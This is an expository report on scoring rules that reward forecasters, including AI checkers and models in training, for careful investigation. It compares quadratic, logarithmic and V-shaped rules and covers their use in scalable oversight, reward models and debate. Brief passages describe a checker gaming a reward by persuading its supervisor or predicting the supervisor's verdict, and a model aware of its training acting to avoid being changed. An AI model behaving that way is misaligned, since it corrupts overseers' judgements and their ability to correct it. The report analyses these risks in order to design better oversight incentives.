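# Scoring rules that reward effortful truth-seeking by AI systems and their overseers

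## Why honest reporting is not enough

A scoring rule is a formula that scores a reported probability once the outcome is known. Weather forecasting is the classic use. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain is neither right nor wrong on any one day, but a weather service still has to tell good forecasters from bad ones. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) credits atmospheric scientists with much of the method. The same formulas apply wherever someone gives a probability and the outcome is later known, which now includes checking the work of artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

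Suppose a checker has to estimate how likely it is that an AI system's answer to a technical question is correct, and knows that about half of such answers are. The checker can follow each step of the answer carefully before reporting a probability, or can type "50%" without reading it. Both reports are honest. But the designer, meaning whoever set the task and the payment, already knew that about half of the answers are correct, and so pays for the second report without learning anything from it.

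In this report, "forecaster" means the person or AI system that may investigate and then reports a belief, as the checker does. Economists and computer scientists also use other names for this role, such as agent or expert. Effort is any work or resources the forecaster puts into improving the belief, such as time, attention, computation, searches or experiments. The forecaster's belief before investigating is the prior, which is 0.5 for the checker, and the belief afterwards is the posterior.

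### Making honesty pay

The most obvious scoring rule, which pays the forecaster the probability placed on whatever actually happened, rewards exaggeration. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives the example of a forecaster who believes that tomorrow will be sunny with probability 70%, cloudy with 20% and rainy with 10%. Reporting these probabilities honestly earns 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54 on average, while reporting that sun is certain earns 0.70 on average.

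Under a proper scoring rule, reporting one's true belief gives the highest expected score. If every other report does strictly worse, the rule is strictly proper. (Some authors, Neyman among them, keep the plain word "proper" for the strict kind.) The best-known example is the quadratic rule, which Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, in the version that keeps scores between 0 and 1, it pays

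1 − (r − x)²

where r is the reported probability of "yes" and x is 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if it turns out to be no. Two lines of algebra show that it is proper. A forecaster who believes p and reports r expects

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²]
= 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

The report r appears only in the last term, a penalty that vanishes exactly when r = p.

The other standard example is the logarithmic rule, which dates back at least to Good in 1952. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster who gave that outcome 80% scores −0.22, one who gave it 1% scores −4.6, and one who called it impossible scores minus infinity. Neyman recommends this rule where the difference between a very low and an extremely low probability matters. It is awkward as a method of payment because an infinite penalty can't be collected,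 so much of the work on effort uses a bounded score, fixed within a range such as 0 to 1.

Both rules belong to one large family. Write G(p) for the expected score of a forecaster who believes p and reports it. For the quadratic rule above, G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p), which is 0.75 at p = 0.5 and rises to 1 at either end. For the logarithmic rule, G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), the negative of Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. Both curves sag in the middle; in mathematical terms, they are convex. Savage showed in 1971 that this is no coincidence. In the rigorous form that Gneiting and Raftery give for yes-or-no forecasts, a rule is proper if and only if some convex function G generates its payments as follows, setting aside technical conditions on infinite scores:

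payment if yes = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r)
payment if no = G(r) − rG′(r)

Here G′(r) is the slope of the curve at r, or any supporting slope if the curve has a corner there. This formula, called the Savage representation, can be pictured as a graph of G over the interval from 0 to 1, with a tangent line at the reported probability r. The line's height at 1 is the payment for "yes", and its height at 0 is the payment for "no". If a forecaster believes p but reports r, their expected payment is the line's height at p. If they report p honestly, it is the curve's height at p. A convex curve never dips below its tangents, so the honest report is at least as good as any other.

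Choosing a proper rule therefore means choosing a convex curve. A flat line counts as convex, and its rule gives the same score whatever the forecaster reports. The forecaster then has no reason to lie, but also no reason to tell the truth or work on the forecast.

### What a careful read is worth

When the checker reads the answer, the checker updates from a prior to a posterior. The checker cannot know in advance which posterior will result, but the possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the prior. A checker who expected to end up at 0.6 on average should already believe 0.6. The expected benefit of investigating, called the information gain, is therefore the average of G at the posterior minus G at the prior. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2022) makes this gain the designer's objective, because a forecaster will investigate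 only if the gain outweighs the effort.

Because G is convex, the gain can never be negative. Nothing in the definition of properness makes it large.

Suppose a careful read would move the checker's probability from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal chance. Under the quadratic rule, the expected score after reading is 1 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.84 in either case, compared with 0.75 without reading, so the information gain is 0.09. If the effort of reading is equivalent to losing 0.10 from the score, reading and reporting honestly nets 0.74, while typing "50%" without reading nets 0.75. The checker therefore skips the read and types "50%", which is still an honest report of the checker's belief.

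Under this version of the quadratic rule, the information gain equals the variance of the posterior, which is the average squared distance that the belief moves. In the example, the belief moves by 0.3, so the gain is 0.3² = 0.09. A quicker read that moved the belief only to 0.6 or 0.4 would gain 0.01. Even a read that settled the question completely would gain just 0.25, a quarter of the score's range. Small pieces of evidence therefore earn very little, and many real checks consist of them.

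The designer could solve this by paying more. Multiplying a proper rule by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, leaves it proper, so doubling all the payments would raise the gain to 0.18, enough to get the answer read. Because unlimited money would remove the problem, Li and colleagues hold the score within a fixed range and ask which rule does best inside it. Rescaling can also weaken the incentive. A rule that pays 0.99 plus one hundredth of the quadratic score is strictly proper, and its payments stay between 0.99 and 1, but it reduces the gain from a careful read to 0.0009.

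A designer may not notice anything wrong in the checker's track record. Forecasts are calibrated if events called 50% likely happen about half the time, events called 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, and so on. The checker who always types "50%" passes this test. Similarly, a climatological forecast in meteorology, which repeats the historical average for the place and season, is calibrated by construction. Gneiting and Raftery point out that such forecasts often lack sharpness, the concentration of probability on particular outcomes. They hold that a good forecast is as sharp as calibration allows. A forecaster has to work to achieve sharpness, whereas repeating an average can be enough for calibration.

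### Where the question comes from

The problem of paying for investigation is older than most of the theory. In 1956 the computer scientist John McCarthy published a paper on how to pay a weatherman, and he recalled its two steps in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik (McCarthy, 1981). First, the client has to make it worthwhile for the weatherman to state his real probabilities. Second, the weatherman can run experiments, each at a cost, and the client wants him to run exactly those the client would run if one person made the decision, bore the costs and kept the profits. McCarthy's solution was to sell the weatherman the client's business and add a fair side bet on the weather at the prior probabilities. As the owner, the weatherman gains from every improvement in the business's decisions, so he will pay for any experiment worth its price.

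McCarthy acknowledged the paper's weak points. Gleason had spotted a mistake affecting the case with just two kinds of weather, but McCarthy had by then lost interest and never worked out what the issue was. The more lasting difficulty is that the weatherman may be unable to afford the business. Bounded scores raise a similar difficulty, because a forecaster with little to lose cannot bear the full consequences of being wrong.

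Osband (1989), in *Optimal Forecasting Incentives*, modelled the problem in a way that economists still use. The forecaster can sharpen a forecast at a constant cost per unit of precision, and the client can verify neither the cost nor the precision. The client wants truthful reports and an appropriate amount of learning, and minimises the sum of the losses from bad planning and the payments to the forecaster. In this model, extra precision eventually costs more than it saves. Clemen (2002) studied an expert who decides how many samples to collect before seeing any of them.

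Most of the work is more recent. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg in 2021 studied a forecaster who buys samples one at a time and stops when the next one is no longer worth its price. Li and colleagues reduced the decision to a single choice, to investigate or not, after the usual scoring rules had failed them in university courses where students grade each other's work and the instructor wants them to read it properly. *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation*, a 2024 survey by Frongillo and Waggoner, describes a significant amount of recent research, with applications in education, contracts and prediction markets. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) sorts the literature by what the forecaster chooses, what the designer knows, how payments are limited and what the designer wants. The best rule depends on these factors, so no single formula has replaced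 the quadratic rule.

### Pay for people and rewards for models

For a person, the designer has to convert the score into pay. At £10 per unit of score, the careful read in the example is worth 90 pence, which the checker weighs against the time it takes. The reward need not be money; in the classroom application it is a course grade. Because someone has to establish the truth before a report can be scored, the designer may score only a random share of the reports and pay a flat sum for the others. The information gain then shrinks in proportion, from 0.09 to 0.009 if one report in ten is scored. Risk aversion weakens the incentive further. In an example from Liu and Saona, an analyst who believes a project will succeed with probability 0.75 faces a quadratic rule scaled to 100. The honest report pays 93.75 or 43.75, for an average of 81.25, whereas "50%" pays a certain 75. A sufficiently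 cautious analyst takes the 75, even after doing the research, because the quadratic rule is proper only for forecasters who care solely about the average payment.

An AI model receives its score during training. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a program assigns the output a number (the reward), and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that outputs with higher rewards become more likely. This works whether or not the model wants anything. If the output ends with a stated probability and the trainers know the right answer, the reward can be a scoring rule. Frongillo and Waggoner note that scoring rules are the same mathematical objects as the loss functions of machine learning with the sign reversed, so models already learn from them routinely. In ordinary supervised learning, however, the model predicts from an input that someone else has chosen. Effort becomes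 relevant once the model can decide to run a search, test code or reason for longer before it answers. Calibration rewards, which reward a model for stating accurate probabilities, are one area where research on scoring rules and machine learning overlaps, and are discussed in "Training AI models with scores that pay for checking".

A person who reads for an hour gives up that hour, but a model in training gives up nothing unless the designer imposes a penalty or a limit, such as a deduction from the reward for each search or a cap on the length of the reasoning. With a penalty of 0.10 per check, the best policy for the model in the example is the same as the checker's, which is to say "50%" and stop. With no penalty, checking raises the expected score whenever it yields any information, though training might struggle to detect a small gain. For example, a quick read that moves the belief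 only to 0.6 or 0.4 raises the expected score by 0.01, while a single score after it can be either 0.84 or 0.64.

Scores are also used to supervise AI systems whose work is hard to judge. An overseer is a human or AI system that judges another system's work. Scalable oversight aims to keep such judgement reliable as AI systems become more capable than the people in charge of them, usually by having AI systems help with the supervision. A more routine tool is the reward model, which developers train to predict human judgements and then use to score another model's outputs during training, because people cannot read them all. Debate is an oversight method in which two AI systems argue opposing sides before a weaker judge, whose decision determines which of them earns the reward. Each of these depends on people or AI systems examining work or arguments closely, so it matters whether they are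 rewarded for that effort.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has asked economists for help with such problems. Its research agenda, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, calls for incentives and mechanisms that steer strategic AI agents towards good outcomes. Its most relevant questions here are what such an agent would choose to reveal and under what assumptions debate fails. The agenda also describes how AI departs from the usual economic model. An employer takes an employee's wishes as given and changes the pay, whereas reinforcement learning changes the agent itself, and a model aware of its training may act to avoid being changed. The agenda does not list the effort of finding things out among its problems, although a model that reveals everything it knows is of limited use if it has not investigated.

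### Honesty, effort and direction

The checker who types "50%" is honest but does no work. A checker can also do the work and then misreport the result, as happens under the naive rule that pays whatever probability the forecaster placed on the actual outcome. After a read that points to 0.8, the checker does best to report 1, and expects 0.8. Without reading, the checker expects 0.5 whatever the report. The read is therefore worth 0.30, more than its cost of 0.10, so the checker reads and then exaggerates. A designer has to secure both honesty and effort, because neither guarantees the other. The V-shaped rule discussed in "The strongest incentive for a single check" secures both, since it preserves the gain of 0.30 and removes the reason to exaggerate.

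A scoring rule can also direct effort at the wrong target. Suppose the designer cannot establish whether the AI system's answer is correct, and scores the checker's report against a supervisor's verdict. The quadratic rule is still proper, but it now elicits the checker's honest forecast of that verdict. Perhaps skimming the supervisor's past verdicts moves this forecast from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2, and takes effort equivalent to a loss of only 0.02. The checker then gains a net 0.07. Reading the answer carefully would still bring a net loss of 0.01, even if it predicted the verdict as well as it predicts the truth. The checker therefore makes an effort and reports honestly, but learns about the supervisor instead of the answer.

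Persuasion can earn an even higher score. If the checker may attach a note to the report, and a confident enough note settles the verdict, then reporting 100% and arguing for it earns the full score of 1. That is 0.25 more than reporting 50%, the same gain that knowing the truth would have brought under the original arrangement. AISI's list of open problems includes the general question of what to reward when reporting a probability changes the probability. Training against a reward model carries a similar risk, because the reward model predicts human approval, and an output can win approval without being correct. In debate, the reward depends on a judge's opinion from the start. The hope is that when both debaters have equal skill and an equal stake, exposing a false argument is easier than defending it, so the effort that goes into winning also goes into finding the truth.

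## The strongest incentive for a single check

Every convex curve gives a proper rule, so a designer who wants a question investigated has to decide which curve makes the investigation most worthwhile. Li and colleagues, whose forecaster simply investigates or does not, set this up as an optimisation problem. The designer and the forecaster share a prior, but the designer cannot see the posterior. Among all proper rules, the designer looks for the one that solves

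maximise: average of G at the posterior − G at the prior
subject to: every score lies between 0 and 1.

The cost of the effort does not appear because a designer who does not know that cost does best by making the gain as large as possible.

Without the bound, the designer could keep scaling up the payments, and many real rewards have a ceiling anyway. For example, *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (Li and Libgober, 2023) treats the score as the chance of receiving an endorsement. The endorsement is worth a fixed amount to the forecaster's reputation, and the designer cannot increase that amount.

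The subtraction matters just as much. If the designer maximised only the average score after investigating, the best rule would give every report a score of 1, and the forecaster would get the full score without investigating.

On a yes-or-no question, the designer can search only proper rules without missing a stronger incentive. Under any other rule, the forecaster has some best report for each belief. The designer can write a new rule that pays, for each reported belief, what the best report for that belief would have earned under the old rule. The new rule is proper and has the same gain and the same range of payments.

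### Why the best curve is a V

Any proper rule that respects the bound has a convex curve G. We can form a new curve by joining the points on G at 0, the prior and 1 with two straight lines. A convex curve never rises above a line segment joining two of its points, so the new curve is at least as high as G at every posterior, and the two are equal at the prior. The average score after investigating therefore rises or stays the same, while the score without investigating doesn't change, so the new curve gives at least as large a gain from investigating as the original rule.

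The new rule's payments also stay between 0 and 1. In the Savage representation, the payments are a line's heights at 0 and 1. The left-hand line's height at 0 is G(0), which the old rule paid for a correct report of 0. Its height at 1 is at least the height there of the old curve's tangent at 0, which was also an old payment, and at most G(1). These three heights all lie between 0 and 1, so both of the line's payments do too. The same argument, mirrored, covers the right-hand line.

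The designer still has to choose how sharply the V bends. Let m be the prior, q the posterior and b the change in slope at the tip. The V's two lines cross at m, so when extended they are b(1 − m) apart at a posterior of 1 and bm apart at a posterior of 0. Each gap is the difference between two scores, so neither can exceed 1. The largest possible b is therefore 1/max(m, 1 − m).

Subtracting a straight line from G leaves the gain unchanged, because the posteriors average to the prior. If we subtract the left-hand line, what remains is zero below the prior and rises with slope b above it. This gives Li and colleagues' formula:

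largest gain = average of max(q − m, 0) ÷ max(m, 1 − m).

The best rule depends only on the prior, which determines the position of the tip and the sharpness of the bend. The posteriors affect the size of the gain but not the choice of rule, so the designer doesn't need to know how reliable the investigation is. The result also covers quantities other than probabilities, such as a grade between 0 and 1, as long as the designer asks the forecaster only for the expected value. The designer then needs to know the prior mean, for instance that the class average is 0.8.

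### A choice between two bets

A V has only two lines, so the rule contains only two pairs of payments, and the forecaster does not need to report a number at all. The designer can offer two bets and let the forecaster pick one. When the prior m is at most one half, the bets are:

- "yes", which pays 1 if the answer is yes and nothing otherwise
- "no", which pays m/(1 − m) if the answer is no and nothing otherwise.

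Before any investigation, both bets are worth m on average, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer either. Any evidence makes one of them better. When the prior is above one half, the two payments are swapped, so the less likely outcome always carries the full payment of 1.

When the prior is exactly one half, both bets pay 1, so the V-shaped rule amounts to paying for a correct verdict. The naive rule, which pays the reported probability, offers a choice between the same two bets, because the checker always reports 0 or 1. This is why the two rules produced the same gain of 0.30 in the earlier example, where the checker started at 0.5.

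The two-bet form is older than Li and colleagues' framework. Zermeño Vallés (2012), in *Essays on the Principal-Expert Problem*, derived it for a client who wants a given amount of effort at the lowest expected payment. In one example, a gambler hires an expert on a basketball game between the Celtics and the Lakers. The best contract lets the expert choose between a payment due only if the Celtics win and one due only if the Lakers win. The expert may even advise the gambler to back one team and then choose to be paid only if the other wins, because the contract does not require the two choices to match. This model lets effort vary continuously, but the proof assumes diminishing returns to effort, and the belief at which the expert switches bets need not be the prior. Li and colleagues allow only one level of effort, but their designer does not need to know its cost.

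### When flaws are rare

Most work that reaches a checker is fine, so a more realistic example starts with an uneven prior. Suppose that 10% of an AI system's answers contain a flaw, and that a careful check flags 20% of answers. A flagged answer is flawed with probability 0.4, and an unflagged one with probability 0.025. (These average to the prior, since 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.1.) The check is informative because flagged answers have four times the usual rate of flaws and unflagged answers have a quarter of it.

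An obvious reward scheme, 1 point for a correct verdict of "flawed" or "fine", gives the checker no incentive to check. Without checking, the checker says "fine" and is right 90% of the time. Checking doesn't change the verdict, because "fine" is still the best verdict on every answer, including a flagged one, which is more likely sound than flawed.

Under the quadratic rule the gain is the variance of the posterior, which is 0.2 × 0.3² + 0.8 × 0.075² = 0.0225.

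Under the V-shaped rule, a "flawed" verdict scores 1 if the answer is flawed, and a "fine" verdict scores m/(1 − m), here 1/9, if the answer is sound. Without checking, either verdict scores 0.1 on average. After a flag, "flawed" averages 0.4. With no flag, "fine" averages 0.975/9, or about 0.108. Checking raises the overall average to 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.108, or about 0.167, a gain of about 0.067.

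| Rule | Average score without checking | Average score with checking | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 1 for a correct verdict | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0 |
| Quadratic | 0.910 | 0.9325 | 0.0225 |
| V-shaped | 0.100 | 0.167 | 0.067 |

If the effort of checking is equivalent to losing 0.05 from the score, only the V-shaped rule makes the check worthwhile. That rule also has by far the lowest average scores in the table, which again shows that a high score does not imply a strong incentive.

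The designer can avoid the low scores by adding 8/9 to both payments whenever the answer turns out to be sound. A "fine" verdict then pays 1 if the answer is sound and nothing if it is flawed, while a "flawed" verdict pays 1 if the answer is flawed and 8/9 if it is sound. A missed flaw therefore loses the whole score, and a false alarm loses one ninth of it. The added amount depends only on the outcome, so it cannot change which verdict is better, and Liu and Saona confirm that both versions are optimal for a forecaster who cares only about the average payment. (Risk aversion is discussed in "Designing a score when costs and evidence are unknown".) A designer paying wages would prefer the original version, which costs 0.167 per checked answer instead of 0.967.

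The same calculation gives a general limit. Let h be the hit rate, the share of flawed answers that the check flags, and f the false-alarm rate, the share of sound answers that it flags. Suppose that at most half of the answers are flawed. A checker who follows the check earns 1 on each flawed answer it flags, which contributes mh to the average. The checker also earns m/(1 − m) on each sound answer it clears. Those answers make up a fraction (1 − m)(1 − f) of the total, so they contribute m(1 − f). The average score is m(1 + h − f), compared with m for a checker who does nothing, and the difference is m(h − f). When more than half of the answers are flawed, 1 − m takes the place of m. For any yes-or-no check, then,

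largest gain = min(m, 1 − m) × (h − f).

In the example, the check catches 80% of flawed answers and wrongly flags 13.3% of sound ones. The difference is 0.667, so the limit is 0.1 × 0.667, or 0.067 again. If a check has more than two possible results, every result that raises the belief above the prior counts as a flag.

This limit applies to every bounded rule. If one answer in a hundred is flawed, even a perfect check is worth at most 0.01, or one hundredth of the full score. A checker who would give up more than that to avoid the work will not do it for a reward based on that answer alone. As an AI system makes fewer mistakes, the largest incentive a bounded score can offer for checking each answer shrinks in proportion to the error rate. The limit is highest, at 0.5, when an answer is equally likely to be flawed or sound.

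The V also requires the designer's prior to be roughly right. "Pay 1 for a correct verdict" is a V with its tip at 0.5, and it fails in the example because both posteriors are below 0.5. According to Li and Libgober, moving the tip away from the prior raises the payoff from doing nothing by more than it raises the payoff from working. A designer who believed that 20% of answers were flawed would set the payment for a correct "fine" at 1/4 and get a gain of 0.05. One who believed 5% were flawed would set it at 1/19 and get a gain of 0.021, slightly less than the quadratic rule gives. An estimate above 40% or below 2.5% would produce no gain.

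Li and colleagues prove that an error of ε in the prior lowers the gain by at most 3ε. This bound is reassuring when the gain is large, but weak when flaws are rare. In the example, it no longer guarantees any gain once the error is just over 0.02. In practice the loss is usually smaller. A thousand past answers with known verdicts would normally be enough to estimate a 10% flaw rate to within about two percentage points, and any tip between 0.08 and 0.12 keeps the gain above 0.047.

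### How far the quadratic rule falls short

The quadratic rule does worst when the prior is one half. Evidence that moves the belief from there by 0.01 in either direction gains 0.01 under the V and 0.0001 under the quadratic rule. Li and colleagues show that when the best possible gain is c, the quadratic rule gains at least c², and sometimes no more than that. It can therefore fall short by a factor of 1/c, which grows without limit as the evidence gets weaker. The rare-flaw check is milder than this worst case, since c² is 0.0044 and the quadratic rule gains 0.0225.

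The comparison is less unfavorable to the quadratic rule than it looks, because the V requires the designer to know the forecaster's prior and the quadratic rule does not. When scores lie between 0 and 1, the slope of G can increase by at most 2 from one end of the curve to the other. The quadratic rule spreads this increase evenly along the curve, while the V puts all of it at the prior.

A designer may have to fix one rule in advance for questions with unknown priors. To analyze this case, Li and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals. However the designer shapes the curve, at least one interval must contain no more than its equal share of the bend. If the evidence moves beliefs only within that interval, where the curve is nearly straight, the forecaster gains little from it. Li and colleagues find that for every fixed rule, there is some situation in which the best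 possible gain is c and the fixed rule provides at most 32c². The quadratic rule always provides at least c², so its worst-case gain is at least 1/32 of the highest worst-case gain any single rule could guarantee. In this sense, it is within a constant factor of optimal. The true shortfall may be much smaller than a factor of 32. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (Chen and Yu, 2021) goes further and identifies conditions under which the quadratic and logarithmic rules are exactly optimal for a designer who does not know what evidence the forecaster will find.

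### What the V does not pay for

The V rewards the forecaster only for finding out which side of the prior the truth is on. Suppose the check has flagged an answer, so that the checker now believes it is flawed with probability 0.4. A second look would move that belief to either 0.9 (with probability one third) or 0.15 (with probability two thirds). Someone deciding whether to discard the answer would want to know which. But both numbers are above the prior of 0.1, so the checker bets on "flawed" in either case and expects 0.4 with or without the second look. The V therefore gives no reward for taking it. Under the quadratic rule, the second look is worth 0.125, several times as much as the original check. The V is optimal for one investigation that starts at the prior, but once the belief has moved, its tip is in the wrong place. "How the shape of the score sets the amount of evidence" deals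 with forecasters who keep gathering evidence.

The reports have the same problem, because every report on one side of the prior earns the same payments. A checker who believes the probability is 0.4 loses nothing by reporting 0.11 or 1, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper. The designer can reliably learn the direction of the evidence from a report, but not its strength, and so cannot use the reported probabilities to pick out the most doubtful answers for an expert.

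The V-shaped rule also leaves a checker who has done nothing indifferent between the two bets, because their expected payments are equal at the tip of the V. The checker may pick either one, and the guess would look like a finding. *ElicitationGPT* (2024), which applies the rule to students' peer reviews, interprets a report equal to the prior as "I don't know". In the rare-flaw example, the designer could offer this as a third option with a certain payment of 0.1. The gain from checking would stay the same, but the idle checker would still be indifferent. Raising the payment to 0.105 would make "I don't know" strictly better than guessing and would lower the gain from checking by only 0.005.

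Li and colleagues suggest mixing in a small amount of a strictly proper rule to make honest numbers strictly best. With 95% of the V and 5% of the quadratic rule, the gain from the original check falls only from 0.067 to 0.064, and any dishonest report lowers the expected score. In theory, the designer can make the loss of incentive as small as they like by shrinking the quadratic rule's share.

In practice, a tiny penalty may not be enough. Under the 95–5 mixture, a checker who believes 0.4 and reports 0.9 loses 0.0125 on average, which a hurried person may ignore and a training algorithm may fail to pick up. The mixture also gives little incentive for the second look, which is now worth only 0.006. Using equal parts of both rules raises the second look's value to 0.0625 but lowers the gain from the original check to 0.045, so the checker no longer does that check if the effort is equivalent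 to losing 0.05.

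## How the shape of the score sets the amount of evidence

Many investigations have no natural end. An overseer estimating how often an AI system gives harmful answers can keep sampling answers and stop at any point. The V-shaped rule rewards the check that moves the belief away from the prior, but may not reward any checks after that. For this kind of work, the designer needs a curve that rewards later evidence enough to justify the effort of gathering it.

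In *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020) model the problem with a coin that lands heads with an unknown probability p, where every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The forecaster has to report the probability that a final flip will land heads. Before reporting, the forecaster can make practice flips at a cost of c each and can stop after any of them. After n practice flips with k heads, the forecaster's estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 2), by Laplace's rule of succession. In the overseer's case, p is the share of harmful answers and each sampled answer is a practice flip.

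Modern weather forecasting works in much the same way, as Neyman points out. Nobody can measure the whole atmosphere, so since the 1990s forecasters have run each simulation many times, usually between 5 and 100, with slightly different guesses about current conditions. If 60% of the runs produce rain in New York next week, the forecast is roughly 60%. Each run takes about the same computing time and adds one more "flip" to the estimate. (The analogy has a limit, since extra runs do nothing about an error that all of them share.)

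### Putting rules on the same scale

Doubling every payment doubles the incentive, so a fair comparison of scoring rules needs a common scale. Neyman and colleagues require that a forecaster who makes no flips and reports 0.5 scores 0, and that one who knows p exactly scores 1 on average across all coins. Without the first condition, a designer could take any rule that met the second, double its scores and subtract 1, which would double the reward for every flip while leaving the perfect forecaster's average at 1.

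The normalised quadratic rule is the earlier 0-to-1 version multiplied by 12, minus 9. Its scores run from −9 to 3, and its expected score function is G(p) = 12(p − 0.5)². The normalised logarithmic rule gives a score of about 5.18 × (ln r + ln 2), where r is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. This score has no lower limit. The scale roughly fixes the average score, but not how low the score for a single bad forecast can be.

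### When the next flip stops paying

Suppose the forecaster has made n flips and now believes q. Heads on the next flip would raise the belief by (1 − q)/(n + 3), and tails would lower it by q/(n + 3). The average squared movement is therefore q(1 − q)/(n + 3)². Over such a short distance the curve G is close to a parabola, so the information gain is half its second derivative G″, which measures how sharply the curve bends, times the average squared movement. After many flips q is close to p and the 3 hardly matters, which leaves

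value of the next flip ≈ p(1 − p)G″(p) / (2n²).

This value falls with the square of n. It drops to the cost c at about

n = √( p(1 − p)G″(p) / (2c) ).

A forecaster could have reason to continue past this point if the next flip is not worth its cost alone but might lead to others that are. Neyman and colleagues prove that such planning makes a negligible proportional difference when the cost per flip is small. Their proof assumes that the curve bends everywhere and that the amount of bend does not change too abruptly.

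The formula implies that even large changes in costs or payments reduce the error only modestly. The number of flips grows as 1/√c, and the typical error of an estimate from n flips shrinks as 1/√n, so the error is proportional to the fourth root of c. If the cost of a flip falls by a factor of 16, the forecaster makes four times as many flips and the error halves. Multiplying all the payments by 16 has the same effect, because the forecaster compares payments with costs. Halving the error again would take another factor of 16.

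### Ranking the rules

Substituting the stopping point into the usual formula for sampling error gives a typical error of (2c · p(1 − p)/G″(p))^(1/4) for a coin with bias p. To get a single number for each rule, Neyman and colleagues raise this error to a chosen power ℓ, average it over all coins and drop the factors that every rule shares. The result is their incentivization index:

Index = ∫₀¹ ( p(1 − p) / G″(p) )^(ℓ/4) dp.

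With ℓ = 1 the index tracks the average absolute error, and with ℓ = 2 the average squared error. Larger values of ℓ give large errors more weight. If one rule has a lower index than another, the theorem guarantees that it has a lower expected error at every cost c below some threshold, though it does not give the threshold. The ranking of two such rules therefore cannot keep reversing as c falls.

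For each ℓ, exactly one normalised rule has the lowest index. A bend near 0 or 1 lifts only a short stretch of the curve, so it adds little to the perfect forecaster's average score and uses little of the designer's budget. For ℓ = 1, the best rule therefore bends very sharply near the ends. As ℓ grows, the best rule's bend shifts towards the middle, where the errors are largest. In the limit, G″ is proportional to p(1 − p), and the typical error is the same for every coin.

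The table compares four known rules with the best rule for ℓ = 1. The spherical rule gives a score of r/√(r² + (1 − r)²) before normalisation. The "hs" rule gives −√((1 − r)/r), and Ben-David and Blais used it in 2020 to prove a theorem about randomised algorithms. The flip counts come from the stopping formula with c = 0.0001. The last four columns, from Neyman and colleagues, give the lowest achievable error as a fraction of the rule's own error, so a value of 1 means the rule's error is as low as possible.

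| Rule | Flips at p = 0.5 | Flips at p = 0.02 | ℓ = 1 | ℓ = 4 | ℓ = 16 | ℓ = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hs | 153 | 288 | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.962 | 0.927 |
| Logarithmic | 161 | 161 | 0.970 | 0.998 | 0.982 | 0.951 |
| Quadratic | 173 | 48 | 0.905 | 0.979 | 0.999 | 0.984 |
| Spherical | 184 | 32 | 0.853 | 0.940 | 0.984 | 0.995 |
| Best for ℓ = 1 | 123 | 350 | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.905 | 0.842 |

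For every ℓ, some familiar rule is close to optimal: hs for 1 and 2, the logarithmic rule around 4, the quadratic rule around 16 and the spherical rule for much larger values. Even small gaps in error are expensive to close, because error falls only as the fourth root of the payments. The quadratic rule's average absolute error is about 10% above the minimum, and removing that excess by paying more would require multiplying the payments by about 1.5.

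The theorem covers only the limit as c goes to 0, so Neyman and colleagues also simulated a forecaster who looks one flip ahead, at costs from 0.1 down to 0.00003. At a cost of 0.1, the forecaster made two or three flips, and the average error was 8% to 16% above the theorem's prediction. At 0.001, it was within 2% of the prediction. The ranking for ℓ = 1 held at every cost except 0.03, where the logarithmic rule had a lower error (0.109) than the "best" rule (0.111). At 0.0001, the average errors were 0.0265 for the quadratic rule, 0.0248 for the logarithmic rule and 0.0241 for the "best" rule.

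### Rare and serious events

The two flip columns matter most to a designer who worries about rare failures. For the normalised quadratic rule, G″ is 24 everywhere. At p = 0.5 the forecaster stops near √(0.25 × 24/0.0002), or 173 flips. At p = 0.02 the same calculation gives √(0.0196 × 24/0.0002), or 48. For the logarithmic rule G″ is 5.18/(p(1 − p)), which cancels the p(1 − p) in the formula, so the forecaster makes about 161 flips whatever the coin. (In the simulations the most flips anyone made at this cost were 171 and 158. The difference of two or three comes from the 3 that the approximation drops.)

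With 48 flips of a 2% coin, the typical error is about 0.02, as large as the probability. With 161 flips it is 0.011. The quadratic forecaster stops early because the rule hardly distinguishes between small probabilities. Reporting 4% when the truth is 2% loses 0.0048 on average under the quadratic rule, the same as making 48 flips, and 0.033 under the logarithmic rule. If the event is a system leaking private data, going from 2% to 4% doubles the harm, but the quadratic rule penalizes that error the same as reporting 52% when the truth is 50%.

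The problem gets worse for rarer events. If p is 0.001, a quadratic forecaster who looks one flip ahead and sees no heads stops after 47 flips and reports about 2%, twenty times the true rate. This happens with 95% of such coins. Under the logarithmic rule, the forecaster would stop after about 140 flips and report about 0.7%. Part of the error comes from the model's assumption that all values of p are equally likely, which makes very low rates seem implausible at the start. But even with a better prior, the quadratic rule gives little reward for more evidence. If the forecaster already believes that the rate is about 2%, give or take 2 percentage points, learning the exact rate is worth only 12 × 0.02² = 0.0048.

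A designer who wants close attention to rare events therefore needs a curve that bends sharply near 0, and has to accept harsh penalties. Under the normalised logarithmic rule, a forecaster who reports 2% scores −16.7 if the event happens, and one who reports 0 has an unlimited loss. The best rules for ℓ = 1 and ℓ = 2 also allow unlimited losses. Capping every payment rules out all of these rules, but Chen and Yu cap only the average payment, so the logarithmic rule is still allowed.

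The best rule for ℓ = 4 is a workable compromise, because its scores stay between about −19.3 and 3.5. If they were scaled down to the quadratic rule's 12-point range, the forecaster would still flip about 80 times at p = 0.02, compared with 48 under the quadratic rule. But the forecaster would gather less evidence about evenly balanced questions, with 108 flips at p = 0.5 instead of 173.

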